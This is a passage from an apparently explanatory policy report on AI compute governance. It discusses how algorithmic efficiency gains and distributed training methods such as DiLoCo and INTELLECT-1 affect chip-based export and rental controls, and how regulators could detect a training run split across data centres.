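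Small developers may not gain this much. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues found that most of the improvement since 2012 came from methods that help more as computing power grows, and that progress for small models had been much slower. Pilz, Heim and Brown also point out in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) that leading developers, who have the most chips, can use the same savings to build still stronger models, so they usually reach a new capability first.

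Falling costs are therefore a bigger problem for some aims than for others. A government can still keep a rival a year behind by limiting the rival's chips, provided the leaders keep using more. But a fixed limit will eventually fail to stop people from training a model that can help make a weapon, because training one will take fewer chips each year. Lowering the limit to keep up would restrict more and more universities and ordinary companies.

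Spreading training across several sites also threatens the controls. In *DiLoCo* (2023), Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind had eight groups of chips combine their results every 500 steps instead of after each one. The resulting model was about as good, and training it took 500 times less communication.

Sending a model's weights less often could make a slow connection tolerable. If each training step takes 20 seconds and sending a trillion-parameter model's weights takes 27 minutes, stopping to send them after every step would leave the chips idle almost 99% of the time. Stopping after every 500 steps would add only about 16% to the training time.

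The DiLoCo models were small, with at most 400 million parameters, so larger projects have had to show that the method still works at their scale. In late 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on up to 14 servers across three continents. The chips were busy at least 83% of the time. The run took about 6 × 10²² operations, and R1 took nearly 70 times as many. At the end of 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the largest runs over the internet were still about a thousand times smaller than the leading training runs but growing considerably faster.

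Distributed training mainly weakens rules that count the chips in each data centre, because it makes splitting a run the size of o1's among 18 sites, each under the rental limit, more practical. The developer would still need more than 13,000 H100s, and spreading them out would not hide them from a registry or a location check. To detect the split, BIS would have to add up each customer's rentals across data centres, so it would need to know who is renting the chips as well as where they are.
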